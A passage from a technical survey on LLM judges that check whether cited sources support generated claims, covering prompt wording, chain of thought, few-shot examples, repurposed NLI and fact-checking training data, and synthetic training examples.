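Yue and colleagues' prompting results are now mostly of historical interest, but they include an unusually clear test of wording. On the 242 examples of AttrEval-GenSearch, GPT-4 scored 85.1 without worked examples and 84.3 with three. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 55.0 without them and 53.3 with them.

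Those GPT-4 figures come from the paper's results table, while its text gives a range of 81% to 83% and doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 may also have been biased, because it was judging claims written by New Bing, which was built on GPT-4. Yue and colleagues warn against over-optimism for this reason.

Each score is an average over four prompts. One used the attribution wording described above, and the other three used wording from NLI, fact-checking and summarization checking. The NLI prompt was one short instruction with the usual NLI labels. The table shows ChatGPT's score with each wording.

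| Wording | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| NLI | 61.7 | 56.1 |
| Fact-checking | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Summarization checking | 58.1 | 50.6 |
| Average | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Without examples, replacing the attribution wording with the NLI wording raised the score by 16.6 points, or about 40 more correct verdicts out of 242, which is far too many to be due to chance. A caption in the paper calls the attribution prompt the best overall, but for ChatGPT without examples it was the worst of the four.

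Yue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was trained on NLI and fact-checking during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. This is plausible, since "entailment", unlike "extrapolatory", is a standard label in datasets used for such training. But the attribution prompt was also longer, gave the model a role and allowed the claim to include a question, and any of these could have contributed.

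Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had judges compare answers with reference answers, either by listing the claims in an answer and checking each one or by applying a rubric to the whole answer. Each design had three wordings. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% to 94% with the whole-answer prompts and 78% with the listing prompts, so rewording the prompt affected its score less than changing the task did. The samples had only 40 to 50 answers, so a six-point spread amounts to two or three verdicts.

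### What a stricter prompt changes

A developer who sees the judge accepting bad claims will naturally tell it to be stricter. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, which accepted too many claims under their basic prompt. They added instructions in three steps:

1. Break the claim and the source into their components.
2. Require direct and explicit support for every component, and avoid reading too much into the source.
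3. Allow some summarizing and inference, and don't be too strict when the wording is vague.

The prompts barely improved accuracy or F1 and mostly changed the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. The third step partly undid the second, which suggests the strict version had started to reject claims it should have accepted.

Suppose a source states that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. One claim is that work began in about 1924, which follows by subtraction. Another is that the bridge opened in 1932 after long delays, which doesn't follow, because eight years may have been the plan. Neither claim appears in the source word for word. A judge that allows inference may accept both and be wrong about the delays, while a judge that demands explicit support may reject both and be wrong about the start date.

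Suppose a judge checks 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, and 20 of each are borderline cases like these. It gets the other 60 right. With a lenient prompt, it accepts 16 of the borderline supported claims and 14 of the borderline unsupported ones. With a strict prompt, it accepts 6 of the borderline supported claims and 4 of the borderline unsupported ones.

| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
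|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 14 | 4 |
| False rejections | 4 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |

The strict prompt lets through far fewer unsupported claims, but its overall accuracy is the same because the judge is hardly better at telling supported borderline claims from unsupported ones. In a product where 90% of claims are supported, the same error rates would make the strict prompt much less accurate than the lenient one. Out of 100 claims, the lenient prompt would wrongly reject about 7 and wrongly accept about 3, while the strict one would wrongly reject about 25 and wrongly accept about 1. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a false acceptance does than a false rejection.

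To raise accuracy, the prompt has to help the judge distinguish the 1924 claim from the claim about delays. Stating which inferences are allowed, such as arithmetic on figures in the source, seems more promising than just asking the judge to be strict. Li and colleagues didn't test a rule this specific.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of a chain of thought. The table gives average macro-F1 on AttributionBench.

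| Judge | In-distribution sets: verdict only | With reasoning | Other three sets: verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Reasoning raised GPT-4's score by 6.1 points on the four in-distribution sets but only 0.9 on the other three. Training can't explain the difference, because neither model had trained on AttributionBench. On all seven sets, reasoning reduced GPT-4's false acceptances and increased its false rejections, much as a stricter prompt would. This suggests that reasoning helped more on the four sets because GPT-4 had been too lenient there. Without reasoning, it accepted an average of 52% of the unsupported claims in those sets and 39% in the other three.

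Reasoning helped GPT-4 on the claims from the 2023 search-engine audit. It accepted 66% of unsupported claims without reasoning and 39% with it, and macro-F1 rose from 59.8 to 71.7, although the share of supported claims it rejected also rose, from 7% to 17%. On the 162 claims from AttrEval-GenSearch, reasoning prevented 10 false acceptances but added 12 false rejections, and macro-F1 fell from 84.3 to 83.3.

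Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two ordinary open models with versions trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The test set had 1,590 claims, with ambiguous cases removed and wrong labels corrected. The reasoning versions scored modestly higher, with macro-F1 rising from 78.1 to 81.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 81.2 to 82.9 for Qwen2.5 32B. A small evaluator that the researchers trained themselves did equally well with and without written reasoning.

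*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that turning on thinking mode helped Qwen3 models locate false statements more accurately on one test set. On another, the models found more false statements and answered "uncertain" less often. This is weak evidence that thinking helps a model judge attribution, because the models were partly checking statements against their own knowledge. According to the paper, thinking helped them recall relevant facts, which an attribution evaluator mustn't rely on. Recalling more facts could even make a judge worse at this task, by giving it more reasons to accept a true claim that the source doesn't support.

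A judge can also list the right evidence and then give a verdict that contradicts it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with evidence on both sides, where the correct verdict was "conflicting". In one condition, the judge first listed the supporting and refuting evidence. Two open-weight judges still gave one-sided verdicts on 58 and 37 of these claims. In 27 and 13 of those cases, respectively, the judge's own list included evidence for the other side. The remaining judges contradicted their own lists even more often.

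Asking for a list of claims has mixed effects as well. In Zhang's comparison, the listing design was 1 to 6 points better at catching answers that contradicted the reference, depending on the judge. Its overall accuracy was 7 to 16 points lower on a dataset where answers also had to be complete, because checking what an answer contains doesn't reveal what it leaves out. The first result is more relevant to attribution, since a claim can be fully supported without repeating everything in the source. But the output format put the verdict before the list, so writing the list could hardly have changed the verdict, and a fairer test would put the list first.

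Asking the judge for a short explanation before its verdict is a sensible default. The explanation usually reduces false acceptances, and a person can read it when a verdict looks wrong. Long reasoning on every claim is harder to justify. The clinical judge agreed closely with the annotators even though its reasoning mode was off and it wrote only the brief explanation the prompt required.

### Whether worked examples help

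The evidence on examples conflicts more sharply. In the 2023 tests, adding three examples to the prompt lowered the average scores of both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, though GPT-4's loss of 0.8 points is only about two verdicts. Examples raised ChatGPT's score by 6.3 points with the attribution wording, where it had scored worst, and lowered it by 5.6 points with the NLI wording, where it had scored best. They seem to have helped when the model had trouble following the instructions and hurt when it could already follow them.

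Seo and colleagues found that adding nine examples to the prompt improved the score of every model they prompted except Qwen2.5 32B, which stayed at 81.2. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8, a larger gain than it got from training on R1's reasoning. Changing the examples made little difference. The prompts with and without examples also had different instructions, which may account for some of the improvement.

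The quality of the examples may explain part of the disagreement. Seo and colleagues used three examples for each of three labels, and checked and edited the reasoning in them. Yue and colleagues used one per label, and their examples, all based on short trivia questions, don't much resemble New Bing's answers. Each of their sample responses gives the label before the explanation, which teaches the judge to decide before it reasons. In one example, the source places Mar del Plata in the east of Buenos Aires Province, the claim places it in the southeast, and the claim is labeled contradictory. That label is debatable, and a judge that learned from it might treat any difference in precision as a conflict.

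Good examples can clarify a definition better than more instructions. The printed guidelines for Yue and colleagues' human annotators accidentally swap the definitions of contradictory and extrapolatory, but the examples below them have the right labels, so a careful reader can work out the intended definitions. For a judge, the most useful examples are probably borderline claims from the developer's own product, with a short explanation before each verdict. These examples have to stay out of the test set, or the measured accuracy will be too high.

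### Repeated sampling and checks on the output

A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their judge three times on each claim and took the majority verdict, with extra runs to break ties. They don't report how a single run would have scored, so the benefit of voting is unknown.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs helps more when the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge with a two-way verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If every claim has an independent 10% chance of an error on each run, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the judge is instead wrong on the same 10% of claims every time, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, at three times the cost. A developer can check how much the errors vary by running the judge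 several times on a few hundred labelled claims. If the wrong verdicts rarely change between runs, repeated sampling adds cost but barely improves accuracy.

Checking the judge's output with ordinary code or a small model takes less compute than calling the judge again. *VERDI* (2026) describes a prompt that has the judge extract the claims, check each one and combine the results, all in a single reply. A program then measures how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source, and a very small NLI model can test whether each step of the reasoning agrees with the final verdict.

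*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) goes further and lets the program override the judge. The judge labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, gives a confidence score, and estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. The program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if at least one passage supports the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more and the evidence covers the claim's assertions. If the judge finds both supporting and refuting passages, the only verdict allowed is "conflicting evidence". This rule would catch many of the one-sided verdicts in *Cherry-pick Override*. For claims that report someone's words, a second model call checks who said what and when.

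A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information", so these checks can also turn correct acceptances into false rejections. They can't catch a misreading if the judge fills in every field consistently with it. The system counts a reply in the wrong format as a technical failure, not as a verdict, which is worth copying because a judge may not keep to the labels it was given. In the study by Leung and colleagues, six models helped to label the test data under a pass-or-fail rubric. At least one model returned a score of one half in 29% of the decisions on which they disagreed.

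## Turning related datasets into training data

A trained evaluator needs thousands of labelled examples, and in 2022 hardly anyone had labelled whether cited sources supported claims. But researchers had spent years labelling similar pairs of texts for NLI, fact-checking and other tasks, and they looked for ways to reuse that data. The simplest way is to use an existing NLI model without changes.

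### An NLI model used unchanged

Bohnet and colleagues did this with AutoAIS, an automatic substitute for human AIS ratings. It uses an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, that its developers had fine-tuned on six datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and SciTail for NLI; FEVER and VitaminC for fact-checking; and PAWS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The model takes the cited passage as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis. It returns the probability that the passage entails the answer, and the answer counts as attributable if that probability is 0.5 or more.

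AutoAIS was tested on question-answering systems that answered real Google queries and cited a Wikipedia paragraph for each answer. Five raters judged each of 1,000 answers per system. The table gives the percentage of attributable answers for the best system of each type.

| System | AutoAIS | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a passage, then answers from it | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Answers, then finds a passage with a trained search model | 53.9 | 55.6 |
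| Answers, then finds a passage by keyword search | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Generates both the answer and a web address | 41.5 | 46.0 |

AutoAIS ranked the four systems in the same order as the raters did, but it scored the bottom two several points too low. Across all the systems in the study, the Pearson correlation between AutoAIS's scores and the raters' scores was 0.96. On individual answers, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems.

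Both results can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are attributable, and an evaluator wrongly accepts 100 answers and wrongly rejects 100 others. Its estimate of the attributable rate is still correct, at 60%, although one in five of its verdicts is wrong. Such an evaluator is good enough to compare two versions of a product but not to decide which sentences a reader sees.

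Bohnet and colleagues also used AutoAIS to choose the best of 50 passages for each answer. The share that human raters accepted rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the first system in the table, so the individual scores are somewhat informative. But once a system picks passages by their AutoAIS scores, AutoAIS can no longer measure that system fairly, because the selection favors passages it wrongly scores highly. They reported only the human ratings for these versions.

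The classifier comes from a project that had already compared ways of checking a text against its source. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) tested 12 methods on 11 datasets. They scored each method by ROC AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gets 0.5. Their T5 model, trained on a single NLI dataset, averaged 0.815 on nine of the datasets, compared with 0.638 for counting shared words and 0.807 for a method that writes questions about the claim and looks for the answers in the source. Averaging the scores of the T5 model, the question-based method and another NLI-based method raised the result to 0.860, which suggests that the three make different mistakes.

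Li and colleagues report that the T5 model from AutoAIS had a macro-F1 of 72.2 on AttributionBench's four in-distribution sets and 80.5 on the other three. GPT-4 scored about the same when it wrote out its reasoning, but the T5 model could be much stricter. On AttrEval-GenSearch, it accepted only 4 of the 81 unsupported claims and rejected 33 of the 81 supported ones.

A smaller NLI model was much less dependable. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested a MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa model on the in-distribution sets. On AttributedQA, which has short claims, it had a ROC AUC of 0.904, the best of eight automatic methods. On LFQA, which has long answers and passages of about 320 words, it scored 0.531, barely above chance. BERTScore, which measures text similarity and is not trained on entailment, scored 0.909 on LFQA and 0.692 on AttributedQA.

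The cause is unclear. Doubling the amount of text the model could read didn't help. Long evidence might be to blame, since the same model was again the best of the eight on HAGRID, which also has long answers but much shorter evidence. But evidence length can't explain everything. When Ding and colleagues compared only examples with 89 to 180 words of evidence, the model still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. The failure isn't common to all NLI models either, since one trained on FEVER reached 0.720 on LFQA. Ding and colleagues advise developers to test candidates on labelled examples from their own data, because a high score on one attribution dataset is a poor predictor of the score on another.

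### Relabelling data from four tasks

Someone who wants more control can train a new model on related datasets. Yue and colleagues did this with AttrScore, a set of evaluators trained on about 64,000 examples from question answering, fact-checking, NLI and summarization checking. For the last three tasks, they kept the original texts and changed only the labels.

| Task and size | Datasets | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
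|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (20,000) | NaturalQuestions | Original answer and passage | Answer or passage altered | Passage replaced |
| Fact-checking (20,000) | FEVER, Adversarial FEVER, FEVEROUS, VitaminC | Supports | Refutes | Not enough info |
| | SciFact | Support | Contradict | Claim paired with a random sentence from another abstract |
| NLI (20,000) | SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, SciTail | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
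| Summarization (3,800) | XSum-Hallucinations | Article with its reference summary | Summary with the most intrinsic hallucination | Summary with the most extrinsic hallucination |
| | XENT | Not hallucinated, or reference summary | Intrinsic or non-factual hallucination | Factual hallucination |
| | FactCC | Correct | None | Incorrect |

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the article, and an extrinsic one adds something that isn't there. The fact-checking examples also include MultiFC, which has 117 verdicts, and PubHealth, a set of health claims. Yue and colleagues kept MultiFC's six most common verdicts and mapped them to their three labels. In PubHealth, they counted "unproven" and "mixture" as extrapolatory.

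The NLI labels convert easily, but several of the others don't fit the definitions of the task. In XENT, a "non-factual hallucination" is a false detail that is missing from the article. Yue and colleagues define a missing detail as extrapolatory whether or not it is true, but the mapping labels it contradictory if it is false and extrapolatory if it is true. An evaluator can learn that distinction only by using outside knowledge, which it is supposed to ignore. In FactCC, by contrast, a summary that gets a date wrong is labelled extrapolatory even though it contradicts the article.

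The reference summaries are worse. XSum-Hallucinations has annotations for five summaries of each of 500 news articles, four by language models and one reference summary. According to Honovich and colleagues, only 255 of these 2,500 summaries (10.2%) contain no hallucination. Even if all 255 were reference summaries, the other 245 references would contain something the article doesn't support. The recipe labels all 500 references attributable, so at least 49% of those labels are wrong. The damage is probably limited, because summarization supplies only 6% of the training data.

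### One question in four forms

Question-answering data needs more work than the rest because it has no examples of bad attribution. A dataset such as NaturalQuestions contains questions, correct answers and the passages where the answers appear, so Yue and colleagues had to make the bad examples. One of their illustrations starts from the question of which apostle had a thorn in his side.

| Change | Claim | Cited page | Label |
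|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paul was an apostle who had a thorn in his side | "Thorn in the flesh", which traces the phrase to Paul the Apostle | Attributable |
| Answer swapped | Phillip had a thorn in his side | The same page | Contradictory |
| Source altered | Paul was an apostle who had a thorn in his side | The same page with "John" in place of "Paul" | Contradictory |
| Source replaced | The apostle who had a thorn in his side is Paul | "Thorn (letter)", about a letter in the Old English alphabet | Extrapolatory |

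The original answer is just "Paul", but search engines answer in sentences, so ChatGPT first combines each question and short answer into a statement. To swap the answer, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, suggests a replacement. To alter the source, a program keeps the claim and substitutes a comparable name in the passage. To replace the source, the program runs a keyword search for passages that match the question and takes a highly ranked one that doesn't contain the answer.

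Altering the source is the most useful of these changes. The claim about Paul is true and appears in the first and third rows with opposite labels, so a model must use the source to label both correctly. Swapping the answer is less useful, because a model could reject Phillip from what it learned about the Bible in training, without using the source.

The Phillip example also depends on the question. Nothing on the page rules out that Phillip had a thorn in his side. The page contradicts the answer only because the question implies that exactly one apostle did. An evaluator given the claim without the question, as in the main AttributionBench experiments, should arguably label the example extrapolatory.

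The last row is too easy. The page about the letter þ shares one word with the claim, and a model can reject it by noticing that the subject is different. The NPR passage in the earlier petrol example is much harder to reject because it is about the right subject. Some replacement passages will be closer to the claim, but a keyword search can't select for passages that nearly support it.

### Results on real and simulated errors

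Yue and colleagues trained ten models on the combined data and tested them on the 242 real New Bing examples in AttrEval-GenSearch. They also made a simulated test set of about 4,000 examples from six other question-answering datasets, using the same kinds of alterations. The table gives overall accuracy for seven of the trained models and for some models that they only prompted, without giving them examples.

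| Model | Real: prompted | Real: trained | Simulated: prompted | Simulated: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3B) | | 75.2 | | 55.7 |
| Alpaca (13B) | 34.7 | 73.3 | 33.5 | 63.6 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | | 72.7 | | 55.4 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 41.4 | 72.1 | 34.6 | 66.0 |
| Flan-T5 (770M) | | 64.5 | | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa (330M) | | 49.8 | | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | | 47.4 | | 63.5 |
| ChatGPT | 55.0 | | 43.2 | |

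On the real examples, training raised the score of Vicuna, an open chat model, from 41.4 to 72.1. The 770-million-parameter Flan-T5, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, beat ChatGPT by 9.5 points. The best trained model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, scored 75.2, about ten points below GPT-4. Because there are only 242 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over the next few models is weak evidence that it is better.

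Some of the improvement in the chat models probably came from learning to use the labels. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, another open model, had an F1 of 8.6 on contradictory claims and 3.6 on extrapolatory ones, so it almost never identified either kind correctly. Training raised these scores to 30.2 and 80.0. Contradictions remained hard for every model. The best F1 on them after training was 44.4, about the same as the 45.0 that GPT-4 scored when prompted without examples.

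The models rank very differently on the simulated test and the real examples. RoBERTa came second of the ten trained models on the simulated test but ninth on the real examples, while the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 came ninth on the simulated test and first on the real examples. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GPT-4 scored 55.6 on a sample of the simulated test, nine points below RoBERTa, but beat RoBERTa by 35 points on the real examples. This is probably because RoBERTa learned to spot traces of how the simulated examples were made, such as a substituted name that doesn't fit its sentence. Examples built from new questions still contain those traces if a program alters them in the same way.

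Wrong labels also weaken the simulated test. When Yue and colleagues checked 50 of its examples by hand, 84% had the right label, though the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 92%. Some of the errors came from the original datasets and others from the alterations, for instance when a replacement answer was also correct or a retrieved passage did support the claim. The training examples from NaturalQuestions probably have similar problems, since much the same process produced them.

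Yue and colleagues also trained models on each source task separately. The simulated question-answering data and the fact-checking data helped most, and combining tasks generally helped further, especially on the real examples. It is unsurprising that the question-answering data helped on the simulated test, because the same procedure produced both. Summarization had far fewer examples than the other tasks, so its smaller contribution is weak evidence of how useful a larger set would be. The comparison between NLI and fact-checking is fairer, because NLI had as many examples. Fact-checking may have helped more because its claims are closer to the factual statements in a search engine's answers.

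### Whether the extra training helped

A trained model's score doesn't show how much the training helped unless someone also tests the model without that training. Yue and colleagues ran this comparison for Alpaca and Vicuna but not for Flan-T5, their best model. Li and colleagues later tested the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on AttributionBench with and without that training, before training either version on the benchmark's own data. The last two columns give the share of unsupported claims that each version wrongly accepted.

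| Test set | Macro-F1: plain | Macro-F1: AttrScore | False acceptances: plain | False acceptances: AttrScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 55.6 | 55.7 | 32% | 65% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 74.0 | 64.6 | 34% | 55% |
| AttributedQA | 79.8 | 80.5 | 30% | 33% |
| LFQA | 75.3 | 71.4 | 13% | 43% |
| *In-distribution average* | *71.2* | *68.1* | *27%* | *49%* |
| BEGIN | 80.2 | 78.9 | 27% | 35% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 82.0 | 76.3 | 12% | 33% |
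| HAGRID | 79.0 | 68.6 | 34% | 54% |
| *Out-of-distribution average* | *80.4* | *74.6* | *24%* | *41%* |

The AttrScore version did worse on both averages and on five of the seven sets. It lost 5.7 points even on AttrEval-GenSearch, the test Yue and colleagues built. That set has only 162 claims here, so the loss amounts to nine more wrong verdicts, but the differences on Stanford-GenSearch and HAGRID are too large to be due to chance.

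On all seven sets, the extra training increased false acceptances and reduced false rejections. On average, the share of unsupported claims accepted rose from 26% to 45%, while the share of supported claims rejected fell from 23% to 11%, so balanced accuracy fell from about 75% to 72%. Most of the change was a shift towards accepting claims, with a smaller loss of ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. If the model gives a probability for each label, a developer might be able to undo some of the shift by requiring a higher probability of support before accepting a claim.

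The comparison isn't entirely fair to AttrScore, which was trained to choose between three labels but scored on two. Plain Flan-T5 is also a strong starting point, because its instruction training already included NLI datasets. Its result at this size may also have been luck, since the plain 11-billion-parameter version scored 67.4 and 71.6, lower than the smaller AttrScore model on both averages.

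Li and colleagues then trained both 3-billion-parameter versions further on AttributionBench's 13,322 human-labelled examples. On the in-distribution sets, the AttrScore version moved slightly ahead, with 77.7 against 76.5, a gap of about 13 verdicts out of 1,610.

In the preprint, AttrScore leads by 84.2 to 80.4 on the other three sets, but the lower figure is almost certainly a mistake. For plain Flan-T5 with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, all out-of-distribution scores, including error rates, are identical before and after training. Training substantially changed both models' in-distribution results, so it can't have left all of these scores unchanged. The project page by Li and colleagues uses the same numbers to repeat the claim that AttrScore leads on two of the three sets. Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Document Attribution*, cite the conference version and reprint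 the same scores for the untrained models, so the comparison in the table stands. The comparison after training needs to be rerun, which is possible because the code and data are public.

Results from larger models give some indirect evidence that repurposed data is useful as a first stage of training. After training on AttributionBench, plain Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.1 on the out-of-distribution sets, compared with 84.2 for the AttrScore model and 83.4 for the T5 model from AutoAIS. Nearly all of that difference comes from HAGRID, where plain Flan-T5 scored 67.7, the AttrScore model 76.6 and the AutoAIS model 77.3. On BEGIN and AttrEval-GenSearch, the AttrScore model and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored almost the same. All three models scored lower on HAGRID than the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did with no extra training.

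Repurposing has worked better on a larger scale. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) describes FLAMe, a family of general-purpose evaluators that Google trained on a wide range of permissively licensed datasets. The paper compares the trained models with their starting point, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 with 24 billion parameters, which is the comparison that was missing for Flan-T5. The trained models did significantly better on almost all of the 12 benchmarks, and they beat every prompted judge in the study on eight, including LLM-AggreFact. Most of those benchmarks test something other than attribution, so the result supports reusing old datasets in general more than it supports the AttrScore mixture.

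### Why the training may not carry over

AttrScore most likely accepted so many bad claims because its negative examples were too easy. A model trained on many unsupported claims paired with pages on other subjects can learn to accept any claim whose page is on the right subject. That rule works on the simulated data but fails on real answers, where even a bad citation usually leads to a page on the right subject. Yue and colleagues warn that their simulated errors may be too simple and too alike.

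Two other results complicate this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, trained on the same data, erred in the opposite direction on ExpertQA, rejecting three-quarters of the supported claims. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, without any of this training, accepted 73% of the unsupported claims in that set. The choice of starting model can therefore matter at least as much as the simulated data.

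Short evidence in the training data is another possible cause. NLI premises are often a single sentence, and Yue and colleagues cut their training inputs at 512 tokens, or about 400 words, so a long article could lose the passage that supported its summary. The best methods in *TRUE* also became less accurate once the source exceeded about 200 words. Training on short evidence could explain the losses on Stanford-GenSearch and LFQA, but probably not the one on HAGRID, which was the largest, because Ding and colleagues describe HAGRID's evidence as short quotes.

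Wrong labels in the source datasets may do more harm than one would expect from their number. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly sampled examples from the *TRUE* datasets, and in 35 of 80 examples that all three of the best methods had apparently misjudged. Wrong labels collect among apparent failures because a correct verdict on a mislabelled example counts as an error. A developer who selects the "hardest" examples for extra training will therefore select many of the mislabelled ones, and should read the selected examples first.

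It is safest to label a few hundred claims from the product and run the plain model on them before training on repurposed data. A higher score on simulated errors doesn't justify using the trained version unless it also beats the plain model on those claims.

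## Training on examples made for the task

Repurposed examples often do not look much like real bad citations, so researchers have since tried to build training data closer to the real task. Some collected human verdicts on real citations, some had language models write documents that narrowly fail to support a claim, and others deleted facts from a database before turning the rest into text. The newest evaluators also train on reasoning written by a larger model.

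### Human verdicts on real citations

Li and colleagues trained a range of models on AttributionBench's human-labelled training set. Average macro-F1 rose by 9.0 points on the four datasets that supplied the training claims and by 4.6 points on the three unseen datasets.

These averages cover the eight models that Li and colleagues tested before and after training: Flan-T5 in three sizes, the larger Flan-UL2, the T5 model from AutoAIS, two AttrScore models and GPT-3.5. They leave out GPT-4, which was available only as a prompted judge, and Llama 2 and RoBERTa, which have no score from before training.

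| Test set | In training data | Average gain | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | Yes | 15.6 | 90.5 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Yes | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| ExpertQA | Yes | 6.4 | 61.8 |
| AttributedQA | Yes | 2.1 | 84.3 |
| BEGIN | No | 9.9 | 91.5 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | No | 2.5 | 85.1 |
| HAGRID | No | 1.0 | 77.6 |

Much of the gain on LFQA comes from the smallest Flan-T5. Before training, it rejected 96% of the supported claims in that set, and training raised its score from 37.2 to 83.3. Training hardly improved scores on ExpertQA. The best model reached only 61.8 there, on a balanced test where guessing gets about 50.

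The gain on unseen datasets matters more to a developer, and it comes mostly from BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies. The average gain of 4.6 points is hard to check because two of the eight models have the duplicated scores described in the previous section. The other six gained about 5 points on average, and those that started lower generally gained more. The largest Flan-T5 gained 9.5 points, while Flan-UL2 fell from 81.3, the highest starting score, to 81.0. Someone who already has a strong evaluator will therefore probably gain little from training it on other people's labels.

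Training also brought the models' scores closer together. On the four familiar datasets, they ranged from 57.3 to 73.6 before training and from 73.8 to 78.5 afterwards, when GPT-3.5 scored slightly below two much smaller models. The models probably learned, in part, how each dataset's annotators applied labels, such as how much inference they allowed. That knowledge raises scores on the same datasets but may be useless on others.

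### Documents with one sentence missing

A developer can't choose which errors a set of human-labelled claims will contain. *MiniCheck* describes two procedures for making examples with known errors. Both use GPT-4 for most steps, and each produced about 7,000 examples.

The claim-to-document procedure starts from about 400 real claims in Wikipedia. One of them states that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, a structure with a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits it into two facts:

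- Fact A: over 5,000 members of the caravan were staying at the stadium.
- Fact B: the stadium has a capacity of 3,000.

GPT-4 then writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. Simplified, they are:

- A1: More than 5,000 people from the caravan are seeking asylum.
- A2: The asylum seekers from the caravan are now camped in the Tijuana Stadium.
- B1: The stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators.
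- B2: Renovations have doubled its capacity.

Next, GPT-4 writes a short news-style document that paraphrases all four sentences without stating the conclusions. The document supports the claim, although the number 3,000 appears nowhere in it. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes another document from only three of the sentences. Without B2, the reader learns that the stadium once held 1,500 people but cannot work out the 3,000 figure.

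The last step pairs every document with fact A, fact B and the full claim, so one claim with two facts yields up to 15 labelled pairs.

| Sentences in the document | Fact A | Fact B | Full claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| A1 missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| A2 missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| B1 missing | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
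| B2 missing | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The table shows why these examples are harder to solve with shortcuts than most repurposed ones. Every document is about the caravan and the stadium, so a model that accepts any claim on the right subject gets all eight unsupported pairs wrong. A model that looks for matching numbers rejects fact B even when the document supports it. Memorizing claims doesn't help, because each column contains both labels. Supported and unsupported pairs differ reliably only in whether the document has both sentences a fact needs, so the model has to check each fact.

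GPT-4 found that 53% of the documents written to lack a fact still supported the claim despite the omitted sentence, and the procedure discards these. For this check, GPT-4 gets only the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts, not the whole document, and decides whether the missing fact follows from them. Judging two or three sentences is easier than judging a page, so the labels should be more accurate than if GPT-4 had judged each document as a whole.

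### Claims drawn from real articles

A model trained only on documents by GPT-4 might learn the habits of GPT-4's prose. The document-to-claim procedure therefore starts with about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each and has GPT-4 write the claims:

1. A program cuts the article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarizes each chunk in one sentence.
2. GPT-3.5 splits the summary sentence into facts, and the facts are recombined into smaller claims as before.
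3. The program removes one sentence at a time from the chunk, so a chunk of eight sentences yields eight shortened versions.
4. GPT-4 checks each fact against each shortened version. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts pass.
5. GPT-4 also checks the facts against the article's other two chunks.

The last step produces especially realistic negatives. News articles repeat information, so another part of the same article may support all, some or none of the summary. Bad citations in real answers often mention the right people and events too, but lack the detail needed to support the claim.

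The labels depend more on GPT-4 here than in the claim-to-document procedure, because nobody planned which sentences a fact would need. Both procedures produce some wrong labels. Three of the paper's authors labelled 40 examples from each procedure without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the settled verdicts in 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the others. With samples this small, the true figures could be between about 65% and 90%. The three people's separate labels matched the settled verdicts 85% and 88% of the time on average, so part of the error comes from claims that are hard to judge. For example, one generated passage mentions a couple living in Spean Bridge after their wedding, while the claim is that they married there.

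### How much the synthetic examples helped

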